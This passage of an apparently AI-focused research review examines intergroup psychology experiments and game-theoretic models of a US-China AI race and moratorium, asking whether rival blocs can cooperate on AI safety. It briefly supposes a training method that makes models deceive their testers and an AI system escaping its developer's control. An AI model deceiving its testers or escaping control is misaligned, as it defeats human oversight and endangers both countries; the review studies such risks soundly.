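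Chinese and Japanese students attacked each other and Americans more often than they attacked compatriots, and students who saw relations between two countries as more competitive attacked more. Jing and colleagues also let attackers switch to another button, which cost both players two dollars but left both with some money. This option separated attackers who only wanted protection, who would switch, from those who wanted to hurt the other player. The researchers conclude that most attacks were defensive.

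They then showed 127 American adults real CNN interviews with experts on economic ties between the United States and China. A more positive portrayal of those ties reduced attacks on Chinese players but not on Japanese ones. A more negative portrayal made viewers angrier about China's rise and increased attacks on Chinese players. This is unusually direct evidence that Americans' hostility to Chinese people responds to what they hear about China. However, the game involved only two individuals and 14 dollars, and a president, unlike a player, can't count on ending a conflict by attacking first.

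Outside the laboratory, people also seem readier to defend their group than to attack another. *The psychology of offensive and defensive intergroup violence* (Kunst et al., 2026) reports that in 58 countries, intentions to commit extremist violence in defence of a group were far more common than intentions to commit it to dominate others. However, the two kinds of intention tended to occur together, and people who plan an attack have a reason to describe it as defence.

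### Rivals who refuse to help

The threat hypothesis explains less well whether people help outsiders. Weisel and Böhm also designed a version of the IPD-MD game in which players cannot hurt each other. Players can keep their money, put it into a pool that helps only insiders, or put it into a pool that helps insiders just as much and also helps outsiders. Anyone who has already decided to give can therefore help outsiders at no extra cost.

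This game involved no threat, yet 60% of football fans who faced their arch-rivals chose the pool that excluded the rivals. Among students who faced the far-right party and gave anything, 85% made the same choice. Rivalry had a large effect on football fans' willingness to help but none on their willingness to do active harm.

Much safety cooperation involves helping others, such as by warning a foreign lab about a dangerous flaw. If an American lab's staff behave like the fans, reducing the threat from China could stop them from sabotaging Chinese models without making them more likely to warn Chinese labs about flaws.

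*In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups* (2019) studied supporters of Thailand's rival Red and Yellow political movements. It included neutral outsiders, so it could separate favouring insiders from discriminating against rivals. Supporters of both movements gave neutral people less than their own side but more than their rivals. Artificial groups showed some favouritism but no such discrimination. The result supports the claim that people treat rivals worse than other outsiders, which the experiment in 42 countries could not test. It doesn't show whether the reason is fear or dislike.

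### Favouring people who will repay

The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi also explained favouritism towards insiders by people's expectations. He argued that people treat their group as a system for exchanging favours. They help insiders because they expect help later from someone in the group, not necessarily the person they helped, and because they want to remain in good standing. They have less reason to help outsiders, who are not part of the exchange, but they need not dislike them.

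Experiments with minimal groups support this view. Participants usually divide money among other people, favouring their own group, and receive whatever others give them. In 1993, Karp, Jin, Yamagishi and Shinotsuka gave some participants a fixed payment instead, so that insiders could not repay them, and the favouritism disappeared. In 2008, Yamagishi and Mifune had people divide money with a stranger. Givers favoured insiders when both people knew they shared a group, but not when only the giver knew and generosity could not improve the giver's reputation.

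The account works less well for groups with a history. Columbus and colleagues stressed to participants that their choices could not influence anyone else's decisions, then measured how much Democrats cared about each party. Democrats still favoured fellow Democrats over Republicans, with a Cohen's d of 0.60. Expected reciprocity can't explain that gap, unless people follow habits from ordinary life even when an experimenter tells them that those habits won't benefit them.

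Yamagishi's account suggests that AI labs share safety information mainly where they expect to get some back. American labs that have never received a warning from China would have little reason to send one, whatever their staff thought of Chinese people. A few useful exchanges could change that, because researchers in both countries might start to treat their profession as a group whose members repay favours.

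### What the threat view predicts for AI

If hostility depends on expected threat, the same two governments should cooperate more in calm years than in tense ones, and more on matters where neither can use the other's information against it. An American lab might readily tell Chinese labs that a common training method makes models deceive their testers, but hold back a test that reveals how to break into power grids. Measures that reduce fear of a surprise, such as a channel for alerts about accidents, should make other cooperation easier.

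The findings about Democrats also suggest that officials who believe their colleagues want to hurt Chinese AI companies may support doing so even if they privately doubt that it is wise. A bloc could then become more hostile because its members' beliefs about one another's views had changed, even if they had learned nothing new about their rival. Respected insiders who argue publicly for cooperation might have the opposite effect.

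On average, the Democrats expected fellow Democrats to spend 19.7 units on harm, close to the true figure of 19.5. If officials in each bloc judge their own side as accurately, an opinion poll will not calm them by showing that their side is less hawkish than they thought.

Observing how labs share harmless safety knowledge would help to distinguish the threat view from the bloc view. Suppose an American lab finds a cheap way to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide. The method would give a foreign lab no military advantage and hardly any commercial one. If fear is what prevents cooperation, the American lab should share the method with Chinese developers about as readily as with British ones. If it shares the method only with the British, the reason is probably dislike, habit or doubt that Chinese developers would return the favor.

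### A threat that may not go away

Someone who holds the bloc view can accept most of this evidence and still expect cooperation to fail. The United States and China have real reasons to fear each other's AI, which can help find weaknesses in computer networks and plan military operations. Columbus and colleagues could guarantee that a Republican attack would have no effect, but nobody can give either government such a guarantee. Steps that one government takes to protect itself may also frighten the other into doing the same, which international relations scholars call the security dilemma. Hostility that depends on threat would then be permanent in practice, and whether it came from instinct or reasonable fear would matter little to a negotiator.

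This is a good reply, but it treats the threat as constant. Jing and colleagues changed how often Americans attacked Chinese players by varying which television interview the Americans watched, although the actual balance of power between the two countries was the same for every viewer. The effect may have faded within a day, but governments can influence how threatening they look and can remove particular dangers without ending the rivalry.

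The reply is also less convincing about dangers that come from neither government. An AI system that escaped its developer's control, or criminals who used a freely available model to attack hospitals, could threaten both countries. None of the experiments here gave two hostile groups a common enemy, so they don't show whether such a danger would bring the blocs together or give each a new reason to blame the other.

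## The view that payoffs and verification decide, not group feeling

Someone can accept the results of all these experiments and still doubt that they matter for AI agreements. A student dividing 100 units decides within minutes and risks pocket money, while a government usually negotiates an agreement for months and a company asks its lawyers what happens if it leaves. On this view, governments and companies cooperate when they benefit and can check that the others are doing their part, and it matters little whether their staff like foreigners. An agreement between the United States and China could then last as long as one between the United States and Britain if the gains and inspections were equally good.

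### What makes cooperation pay

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Askell and Brundage were working at OpenAI at the time. The paper's concern is a race to the bottom on safety. One company spends less on testing so that it can release sooner, and its rivals cut their own testing to keep up. The companies end up in much the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems.

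Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, but they don't usually race like this. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for whoever sells them. The pressure on AI companies is weaker, because customers can't easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never used it.

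The choice can be written as a game between two companies, each of which either develops AI responsibly or cuts corners. For one of them, let a be the value of both being careful, b the value of being careful alone, c the value of cutting corners while the other is careful, and d the value of both cutting corners. If p is the probability that the other company will be careful, being careful is the better choice when

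p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

Askell and colleagues derive five conditions that favour cooperation:

- High trust (a larger p): each company expects the other to keep its word.
- Shared upside (a larger a): customers buy more AI when the whole industry has a good safety record, for example.
- Low exposure (a larger b): a company that tests alone loses a few weeks of sales and not its whole market.
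- Low advantage (a smaller c): a company that skips its tests pays a fine that uses up most of the profit.
- Shared downside (a smaller d): everyone expects to suffer if everyone cuts corners.

Suppose a is 10, b is −5, c is 8 and d is 0. Being careful is then the better choice if p is above 71%. A fine that reduces c to 5 would lower that threshold to 50%. If c were 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would make being careful the better choice.

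Group feeling can still enter this inequality. An executive who enjoys seeing a foreign rival lose puts a higher value on c, and one who assumes foreigners cheat assigns a lower p. Someone who thinks payoffs decide the outcome must also hold that these effects are small compared with those of money, law and inspection.

Askell and colleagues don't test that claim. They mostly assume that companies want only profit, a simplification they make because they think other motives nearly always favour responsible development. That may be right for two companies in California, but it is more doubtful for companies in rival blocs, because the wish to beat another country favours speed.

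Their examples of self-regulation suggest that it works better when a regulator backs it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry organisation, inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. This may be because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor the nuclear programme and impose real penalties. Nobody could easily do the same for American and Chinese AI companies together.

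### A model in which stopping can pay

Governments have the same kind of choice on a larger scale. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that stopping the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost all economically relevant work, can serve a country's own interest if its government thinks that losing control of it would be bad enough. They dispute the usual objection to a moratorium, which is that each country does better by continuing regardless of what its rival does.

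The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses once whether to pause or race. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so if it wins, it wins safely. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss, in which the rival wins without a catastrophe, is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. A catastrophe has a payoff of −C for each state, so C = 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

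If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With no lead, P is 50%. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). When σ is 0.1, one of the values that Roussel and colleagues use, this raises an even chance to 82%.

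Take two evenly matched states, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2. If both pause, each has an even chance of a prize worth 1, so each can expect 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, but each win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55 on average, so it can expect 0.45. Racing alone is therefore worse than pausing together. The model's formulas give these payoffs for one of the two states:

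| This state's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| Race | 0.45 | 0.13 |

Each state does best by making the same choice as its rival. A mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, but the race leaves both states much worse off. By the inequality above, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will pause too.

The condition for joining a pause that the rival is keeping is

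C ≥ (W / 0.15) · (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) · L − 1

where L is the state's chance of losing if both pause. For the evenly matched states, this comes to about 1.6. Once C reaches about 8.9, a state would pause even if its rival raced. The next table shows how much trust a pause requires as the fear of catastrophe grows.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Stable outcome | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
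|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | No level is enough |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | 79% |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | 20% |
| 9 | Both pause | None |

Group bias could decide the outcome in the second row. If it lowered American confidence in China from 85% to 70%, a pause that would otherwise hold would fail. The same drop would not change the outcome in any other row.

When one side is ahead, the other is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the frontrunner has an 80% chance of winning if both pause. It would join a mutual pause at almost any value of C, because it expects to win anyway. The laggard would refuse until C reached about 3.1, because it has a much better chance of winning if it races. If the United States were ahead, Beijing would be more reluctant to pause, even if both governments feared a catastrophe equally.

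Roussel and colleagues also include hostility between the two states in W. When W falls from 1 to 0.7, the value of C at which evenly matched states can agree to pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Hostility therefore still matters in the model, because more of it means that states must be more fearful before they can agree to a moratorium.

### The assumptions that carry the result

The 15% risk is an informed guess that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 people, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If racing carried a risk of only 5%, evenly matched states would not join a pause until C reached about 2.9, even though racers in the model would also gain less speed.

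In this model, a state also gives up very little by pausing. A pause removes all the risk, and one of the states still ends up with a safe superintelligence, so a state that pauses gives up only a better chance of being the winner. A real moratorium might last for decades without anyone learning how to build superintelligence safely. Both countries would then go without the medicine and wealth it might have brought, and a government impatient for those benefits would be harder to keep in the agreement than a state in the model.

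Both states also have the same value of C. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments act on the danger they perceive, and argue that this perception is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, polls of Americans, and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain the same year. This evidence reveals little about how Chinese leaders would weigh a catastrophe against an American victory. Two of the seven researchers are also not neutral on the question, because they belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and later called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

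Finally, the model has no cheating, because neither state promises anything. A government that agreed to pause would want to know whether its rival had paused too. Suppose, in the example with C = 2, that each state would immediately notice if the other began to race, and would begin racing too. A state that cheated would get 0.13 instead of 0.45, and the state that had trusted it would get 0.13 instead of −0.06. Neither would gain by cheating or lose by trusting the other, so distrust of foreigners would stop mattering.

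This is the best argument that verification can replace goodwill. In practice, though, evidence comes late and is often ambiguous. Askell and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement, and that companies may neglect safety unintentionally. An inspector who finds an unexplained building full of chips has to guess what it is for, and a general suspicion of foreigners could affect that guess.

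### The same reasoning as a reason to race

People who expect a race can reason about payoffs in the same way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) do so without a formal model in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Leonard Dung also worked on the moratorium model. In their account, developing powerful AI is faster and easier without worrying about safety, so a race would take time and money away from safety research. It would also make the two countries more secretive and less able to do that research together. The least cautious developer could end up setting the level of risk for everyone.

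They quote Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, and Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, two technology executives, on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three warn that officials who thought this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse. In the moratorium model, when C is 1, each state likewise races and accepts a 15% chance of ruin, although both would be better off pausing. Taken literally, the slogan describes a worse case than any in the model, where a safe defeat is never worse than a catastrophe. A government that preferred ruin to defeat would keep racing however well its rival behaved.

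Rendall and colleagues don't think a race is inevitable. They see little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to try. That scenario fits the threat hypothesis at least as well as it fits a theory of payoffs, because a belief about the other side would start the race.

Rendall and colleagues also give a good example of rivals helping each other. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans did not have to like Russians to want to stop a rogue officer from using Soviet weapons. Rendall and colleagues expect rivals to have a similar reason to share methods for keeping AI under control, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

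The football fans' refusal to help their arch-rivals is weak evidence that rival AI labs won't share safety methods, because the fans had nothing to gain by helping. An American lab that gave a Chinese lab a way to keep its models under control would also be protecting Americans.

### Whether organisations leave group psychology behind

Organisations may behave more sensibly than students in a laboratory because their negotiators are professionals, and lawyers and other officials read agreements before they take effect. Ministries and large companies also expect to deal with each other for decades, which makes a quick gain from cheating less attractive. Cohen and Insko (2008), in *War and Peace*, list four possible ways to reduce conflict between groups: attention to future consequences, independent leadership, empathy for the other group, and coordination.

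The tendency of groups to compete harder than individuals, which psychologists call the discontinuity effect, counts against this. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003) found the effect in a review of 130 comparisons, mostly from games like the prisoner's dilemma. They attribute the effect to fear that the other group will cheat and greed for what one's own group could gain by cheating.

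The effect was larger when the members of a group decided together, when the two sides could talk freely and when their interests conflicted sharply. All three conditions apply to negotiations between Washington and Beijing. Talking widens the gap apparently because it helps individuals more than groups, which are quicker to doubt a promise or exploit one. The effect was smaller when the experimenters made the opponent respond to each move in kind than when the opponent always cooperated or was free to choose. Governments can also respond in kind, so this finding favours the view that incentives can restrain a group.

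These results make it hard to argue that group psychology disappears once an organisation is in charge. They give much less support to the view that cooperation will divide along national lines. The groups in such experiments are often students from a single university, who compete harder simply because they are acting as groups. If the discontinuity effect applies to AI companies, it should make cooperation harder between two American labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as between an American lab and a Chinese one.

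### Answering to one's own side

In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015) tested how people behave when they must answer to their own side, as diplomats do. They recruited 236 female students at the University of Southampton to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Some played as individuals. Others belonged to three-person groups that expected to share their earnings equally, and each played against a member of another group. The two players could see and hear each other for a minute before deciding.

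The experimenters told half of the participants that they would later meet the others on their side of the room to discuss their choices. The rest expected their choices to stay private. The table gives the share who chose to compete.

| Expected to explain the choice? | Individuals | Group members |
|---|---|---|
| No | 17% | 26% |
| Yes | 14% | 50% |

Having to explain themselves nearly doubled competition between groups but made no significant difference to competition between individuals. When choices were private, the difference between groups and individuals could have been due to chance.

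Whether or not they would have to explain themselves, about half of the group members thought their own side wanted them to compete. That belief clearly predicted what they did only if they expected to meet the others. The Democrats in Columbus and colleagues' study likewise responded more to what they expected from their own side than from Republicans.

Wildschut and colleagues summarise earlier studies with similar results. Group leaders who had to answer to their groups competed more than leaders who did not. Representatives who had to answer to their groups also made fewer concessions in negotiations and were less likely to reach agreement. Another experiment compared what the members of three-person groups wanted individually with what they decided together. Groups competed 91% of the time when two of the three members wanted to compete, but cooperated only 48% of the time when two wanted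 to cooperate. An interagency committee with a similar tendency could reject a safety agreement that most of its members had favoured before the meeting.

The pattern may not be the same everywhere. In one negotiation study, accountability made representatives more competitive if they had individualistic values and more cooperative if they had collectivist ones. The study compared people's values in a bargaining exercise, and nationality is a poor guide to those values, so it doesn't show that Chinese negotiators will become more flexible when Beijing watches them closely. Students of any country also differ from career diplomats. The Chinese and American students whom Jing and colleagues tested are closer in nationality to the people who would negotiate an AI agreement, but they acted on their own behalf and weren't accountable to anyone.

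### When one side is stronger

An experiment on power gives some reason to doubt the moratorium model's implication that a frontrunner should be the easier party to bring into a pause. In *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025), 398 Southampton students played one round of a similar game, either as individuals or as members of a group that would supposedly decide by majority vote. Some had more control than the other side over their own earnings or over the other side's earnings.

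Groups again competed more than individuals, by 74% to 63%. Stronger players competed more than weaker ones, by 80% to 65%, and players with equal power competed least, at 57%. The stronger players cared more than the weaker ones about out-earning the other side but were not significantly more afraid, which suggests that they competed because they wanted to win.

This doesn't refute the model. In the experiment, competing earned more whatever the other side did, and nobody could destroy everything by competing too hard. Wildschut and Insko also tested only a single round, and they note that the prospect of many rounds could restrain the stronger side. A country with a large lead in AI might well pause if it thought racing could kill its own citizens. But if its leaders also value the size of their lead, W will be higher than security and trade alone would make it, and they will give up less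 for safety.

### Rehearsing an AI race

Some people who work on AI have acted out these decisions in a simulation game called Intelligence Rising. Players form teams representing governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu. Each turn, the teams decide how to spend their research budgets and choose two policy actions, which they can keep secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

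Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024 in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Four of the games were for AI companies, and in at least ten, most players worked in AI development or governance. Blocs typically formed along national lines, with American companies siding with the United States and Chinese companies with China. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only after a government intervened, for instance by nationalising a company. Deception was common even when the teams had agreed to slow down. The side losing a race often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

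Love of country is an unlikely explanation for this result, even though the result seems to fit the view that cooperation between blocs will fail. About half of the games took place in Britain, and none of the in-person games took place in China, so many of the people who played Baidu and sided with Beijing were presumably not Chinese. They may have sided with Beijing because it had power over their company, or because they thought a real Chinese company would. Either way, blocs can form without the national feeling that the experiments on parochial altruism measure.

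The games also give reason to doubt that cooperation inside a bloc is easy. Companies raced against one another and often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. A government would need to inspect its own developers as well as its rival's.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. The facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and reported their own impressions. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Players also knew that nobody would die in their wars.

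Facilitating the games led Gruetzemacher and colleagues to see a guarantee of autonomy for both democratic and nondemocratic governments as critical to an agreement's success. The moratorium model suggests why this could work. If each government believed it would survive the other's victory, W would fall, and both could agree to stop at a lower level of fear.

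## Whether people punish outsiders more than they reciprocate with them

People who expect cooperation between the blocs to fail may be assuming that people punish outsiders readily but are slow to return their favours. If that is true, a Chinese lab that broke a testing agreement would lose more goodwill in the United States than it could win back with a useful warning, and relations would get worse even if the lab did as much good as harm. Most experiments can't test this assumption because they measure either punishment or generosity, but not both.

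### What an experiment would have to measure

Reciprocity includes repaying harm as well as help, so the claim is about how its two halves compare. Let P be the amount people take from someone who cost them a certain sum, and R the amount they give to someone who benefited them by the same sum. Researchers would need both amounts for outsiders (Pₒ and Rₒ) and for insiders (Pᵢ and Rᵢ), because people who punish everybody more than they reward them are not showing group bias. The extra lean towards punishing outsiders is

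(Pₒ − Rₒ) − (Pᵢ − Rᵢ) = (Pₒ − Pᵢ) + (Rᵢ − Rₒ)

The right-hand side splits this lean into extra punishment for outsiders and smaller rewards for them. Suppose someone takes 4 dollars from an outsider who cost them 10, but 3 from an insider who did the same. They give 3 dollars to an outsider who earned them 10, but 5 to such an insider. The lean is 3 dollars, of which 1 comes from harsher punishment and 2 from smaller rewards. A government with this bias would do more to correct it by rewarding helpful foreign labs as much as domestic ones than by softening its sanctions.

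The experiment should also include people who belong to neither group, to separate harshness towards outsiders from leniency towards insiders. It should include outsiders who kept the rules as well, to separate punishment from general hostility.

### Observers who punish on someone else's behalf

Schiller, Baumgartner and Knoch (2014), in *Intergroup bias in third-party punishment*, made both of these comparisons. They showed 89 students in Switzerland the results of earlier prisoner's dilemmas and told them which football club or political party the players supported. In the main cases, a supporter of the student's own side had handed over 20 points and the other player had kept everything, so the defector ended with 60 points and the cooperator with none. The defector was a rival, a fellow supporter or someone with no affiliation. The student had 10 points per case and could spend each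 one to take three from the defector. In other cases, both players had cooperated.

| Player's affiliation | Points spent after defection | Points spent after cooperation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 3.85 | 0.93 | 2.92 |
| None | 2.61 | 0.19 | 2.42 |
| Student's own side | 1.99 | 0.11 | 1.88 |

Students spent almost twice as much on punishing rival defectors as on punishing defectors from their own side. About two-thirds of that gap was harshness towards rivals, and the rest was leniency towards their own side. But students also took money from rivals who had cooperated, and this general hostility accounts for more than half of the harshness. The last column is a better measure of how they responded to the defection itself, and it shows that rivals still got about 55% more punishment than fellow supporters.

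When Schiller and colleagues also asked students about their motives, those who were especially harsh on rivals tended to want retribution and to expect satisfaction from punishing. They were no more interested than others in improving the rivals' future behaviour. If officials felt the same way, they might keep sanctions on a foreign developer after it had fixed the problem.

Bias can also affect how serious an offence looks. In *Group membership and adolescents’ third-party punishment* (2023), 306 Chinese pupils read about a singer who won 100 yuan with a partner and kept 80 of it. Those who imagined the singer as a classmate chose a milder punishment than those who imagined a pupil from another class. Boys also judged the same split less unfair and felt less angry when a classmate was responsible. A regulator could believe in good faith that a domestic lab's breach was less serious than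 an identical breach by a foreign lab.

The threat people expect from an offender may explain part of the pattern. In *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment*, Xiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked Chinese undergraduates to imagine that a friend or a stranger had divided 100 yuan unfairly with someone else. Students were more lenient with a friend who had cheated a stranger than with a stranger who did the same, but they became harsher if the friend had cheated another friend. In the final experiment, students spent an average of 32 of their 50 yuan on punishing a 90–10 split when the victim had the same relationship to the offender as they did, and 24 yuan when the victim did not. Someone who cheats one friend may cheat another, and perceived threat accounted for about a third of this difference.

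This reasoning fits the results from Papua New Guinea, where observers reacted strongly when an outsider cheated one of their own but much less when outsiders cheated each other. It also implies that Washington would respond more strongly to a Chinese developer that harmed people in Britain than to one that harmed people in China, because Americans and Britons are both foreigners to the developer. But Xiang and colleagues studied hypothetical friends and strangers, not groups, and they measured the sense of threat without manipulating it.

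None of these observers could reward anyone for good conduct. In *Impact of Social Identity Complexity in Unfair Events on Intergroup Bias*, observers could compensate victims, and they compensated insiders most often, unaffiliated people less often and outsiders least often. This suggests bias reduces help as well as increasing punishment, although compensating a victim is not the same as returning a favour.

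### Victims who punish for themselves

A government whose own citizens suffer from a breach is closer to a victim than to an observer. In *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection*, Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024) ran two online studies of Americans to test how victims respond. One player, the decider, chose between two gambles for dividing a dollar. The selfish gamble had a two-thirds chance of giving the decider everything and a one-third chance of an even split. The fair gamble had the opposite odds. A decider could choose fairly and still get all the money, which let the researchers separate intentions from results.

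In one study, a word puzzle sorted 659 people into Team Cat and Team Owl. Some of them could add up to 30 cents to the pay of a "decider", a player who had made a choice about dividing money, or take up to 30 cents away. Doing so cost them nothing, and a single scale measured both reward and punishment. On average, they gave 10 cents to deciders who chose fairly and produced an even split, and took 14 cents from deciders who chose selfishly and got everything. Deciders from the other team received about 2 cents less than deciders from the participant's own team. This gap did not reliably depend on what the decider had chosen or how the money was divided.

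That is nearly a direct test of the premise, and it offers little support. Participants rewarded outsiders slightly less and punished them slightly more, by roughly the same amount, so the bias against outsiders was about as strong in response to fairness as to selfishness. The teams meant almost nothing to their members, though, so the result may not apply to groups that dislike each other.

In the other study, Loustau and colleagues grouped 600 people by their views on abortion. Participants could take 30 cents from the decider or do nothing. They punished opponents in 42% of cases, people with no strong view in 33% and allies in 29%. The difference between the last two rates could be due to chance, so the bias seems to have been mainly harshness towards opponents.

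Other participants could replace the decider with someone new instead of imposing a fine. They rejected opponents 47% of the time and allies 44% of the time, and Loustau and colleagues found no reliable effect of group membership on these choices. The researchers' explanation is that people choosing a partner think mostly about their own interests, whereas punishment also expresses a group's standards. Governments that behaved like this would impose heavier sanctions on a foreign partner than on a domestic one, but would be no quicker to stop working with it. However, the replacement always came from the same group as the rejected partner, so participants couldn't avoid opponents altogether, whereas a government can by leaving an agreement.

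Here too, participants punished some people who had behaved well. Counting both fines and rejections, they punished 12% of opponents who had chosen fairly and produced an even split, compared with 4% of allies who had done the same. When the decider had been selfish and got everything, they punished 79% of opponents and 71% of allies. The gap was 8 percentage points in both cases, so participants seem to have punished opponents for their views in addition to the usual punishment for their conduct.

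### When insiders get harsher treatment

Some research finds the reverse bias. In the black sheep effect, people judge an insider who misbehaves more harshly than an outsider who does the same thing, perhaps because they expect more of insiders and want to protect their group's standards. *Exemplary Self-Discipline, Leniency towards Others*, a study of how people rebuild broken trust, found that participants restored trust more readily with outsiders than with insiders, and it offers the same explanation.

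Whether people judge outsiders or insiders more harshly may depend on how certain they are of guilt. Schiller and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment by van Prooijen in which people judged outsiders more harshly when guilt was uncertain but insiders more harshly when it was certain. In Schiller and colleagues' own experiment, a defector might have kept the points out of fear that the partner would do the same, which gave students a reason to excuse people on their own side. A clear inspection report could remove a government's excuse for being lenient with its own developer.

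But people who judge someone harshly don't always punish them harshly. In *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants* (Rullo, Presaghi and Livi, 2015), 52 students played a competitive game in groups of four. They rated an aggressive insider worse than an aggressive outsider but did not retaliate more against the insider. *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19* (Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter, 2026) found that people judged insiders who broke pandemic rules more harshly than insiders who followed them. This shows that people care about their group's rules, but it is weak evidence for the black sheep effect because it doesn't compare insiders with outsiders.

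Studies more often find leniency towards insiders than harshness towards them. The paper on Chinese pupils cites reviews and meta-analyses which found that children, adolescents and adults punish outsiders more harshly, and *The influence of social value orientation and group relations on fairness norms* also calls leniency towards insiders the majority finding. However, the pupils could punish at no cost to themselves, and the paper on them mentions a 2019 study by Yudkin and colleagues in which people policed their own group more when punishment was costly. Loustau and colleagues expect the same bias whether punishment is costly or free. The disagreement matters for AI because sanctions on a foreign developer are usually costly to impose.

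### Twenty rounds with a shared problem

All the earlier experiments in this section concern single offences. *The effect of punishment on cooperation in a multilevel public goods game*, by Kitakaji and Inaba, is closer to the situation of two blocs that share a problem and must keep dealing with each other. They put 120 students at a Japanese university into groups of six, each divided into two trios that stayed together for 20 rounds. Each round, every student divided 40 points among the three uses in the table below. Half of the students could also punish anyone in their group of six, spending one point to take away three.

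| Use of a point | Return to the giver | Total return | Share without punishment | Share with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 1 | 1 | 52.6% | 25.2% |
| Local account, for the trio | 0.67 | 2 | 26.4% | 31.0% |
| Global account, for all six | 0.50 | 3 | 21.0% | 43.8% |

Keeping a point was always best for the individual, but the six students together earned the most by using the global account. If all of them had put everything into the global account, each would have earned 120 points per round, compared with 80 from the local accounts and 40 from keeping everything.

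Giving to the global account more than doubled when students could punish one another. Giving to the local account rose less, and the rise was statistically significant under some methods of analysis but not others. Students spent 0.59 points per round punishing each insider and 0.49 punishing each outsider, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both trios mainly punished people who gave little to the global account. They also punished insiders who gave little to their own trio, but were less concerned about whether outsiders gave to the other trio.

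This is good evidence that dividing people into groups need not bias how they punish. American and Chinese regulators might similarly punish whoever endangered everyone, and leave each other's domestic arrangements alone. But the groups of six varied around the average, with some moving towards the global account and others towards their local ones. Punishment helped people settle on a norm, but not necessarily the best one.

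The higher contributions were worth about 20 points per student per round, but punishing and being punished used up about half of that, and the remaining difference in earnings could have been due to chance. Kitakaji and Inaba also note that in an earlier experiment of this type, by Otten and colleagues, punishment increased cooperation only when the players had practised on a simpler public goods game.

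In the experiment, the trios had no history of rivalry, and every student could see exactly what everyone else had contributed. A history of rivalry and uncertainty about contributions both make punishment between blocs difficult.

### Repaying a person's group

People also reward or punish members of a group for what another member did. For example, if a Chinese start-up broke a promise to an American lab, the lab might stop sharing warnings with Alibaba. Hugh-Jones, Ron and Zultan (2018) call this group reciprocity. In *Humans reciprocate by discriminating against group peers*, they tested it with 192 participants in teams of four.

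Participants first played a trust game with someone from another team. A sender had 150 tokens and could pass any number to a responder. The experimenters tripled whatever the sender passed, and the responder could return any amount. Then each participant divided 70 tokens between two other people. One was either their former partner or one of that partner's teammates, who had played no part in the game, and the other came from a neutral team.

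Senders gave their former partner about 17 tokens more if the partner had returned everything than if the partner had returned nothing. For the partner's teammates, who had not been involved, the difference was about 9 tokens, a little over half as large.

Responders, by contrast, rewarded or penalised the sender personally but did not reliably extend this to the sender's teammates. Hugh-Jones and colleagues suggest that a sender who passes little may only be cautious, whereas a responder who keeps the money has clearly betrayed the sender's trust. If that is right, a lab that refused to share its research would damage only its own reputation, but a lab that misused confidential research it had accepted would damage the reputation of every developer in its country.

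The experiment doesn't show whether people repay harm to a group more strongly than help. Hugh-Jones and colleagues estimated a single slope from the worst treatment to the best and left the comparison for later research. Senders gave their partners' teammates an average of 34.4 tokens, just under an even split of 35, so any losses and gains nearly cancelled out. But this average depends on how many partners happened to be generous. Dividing the tokens also cost the participants nothing.

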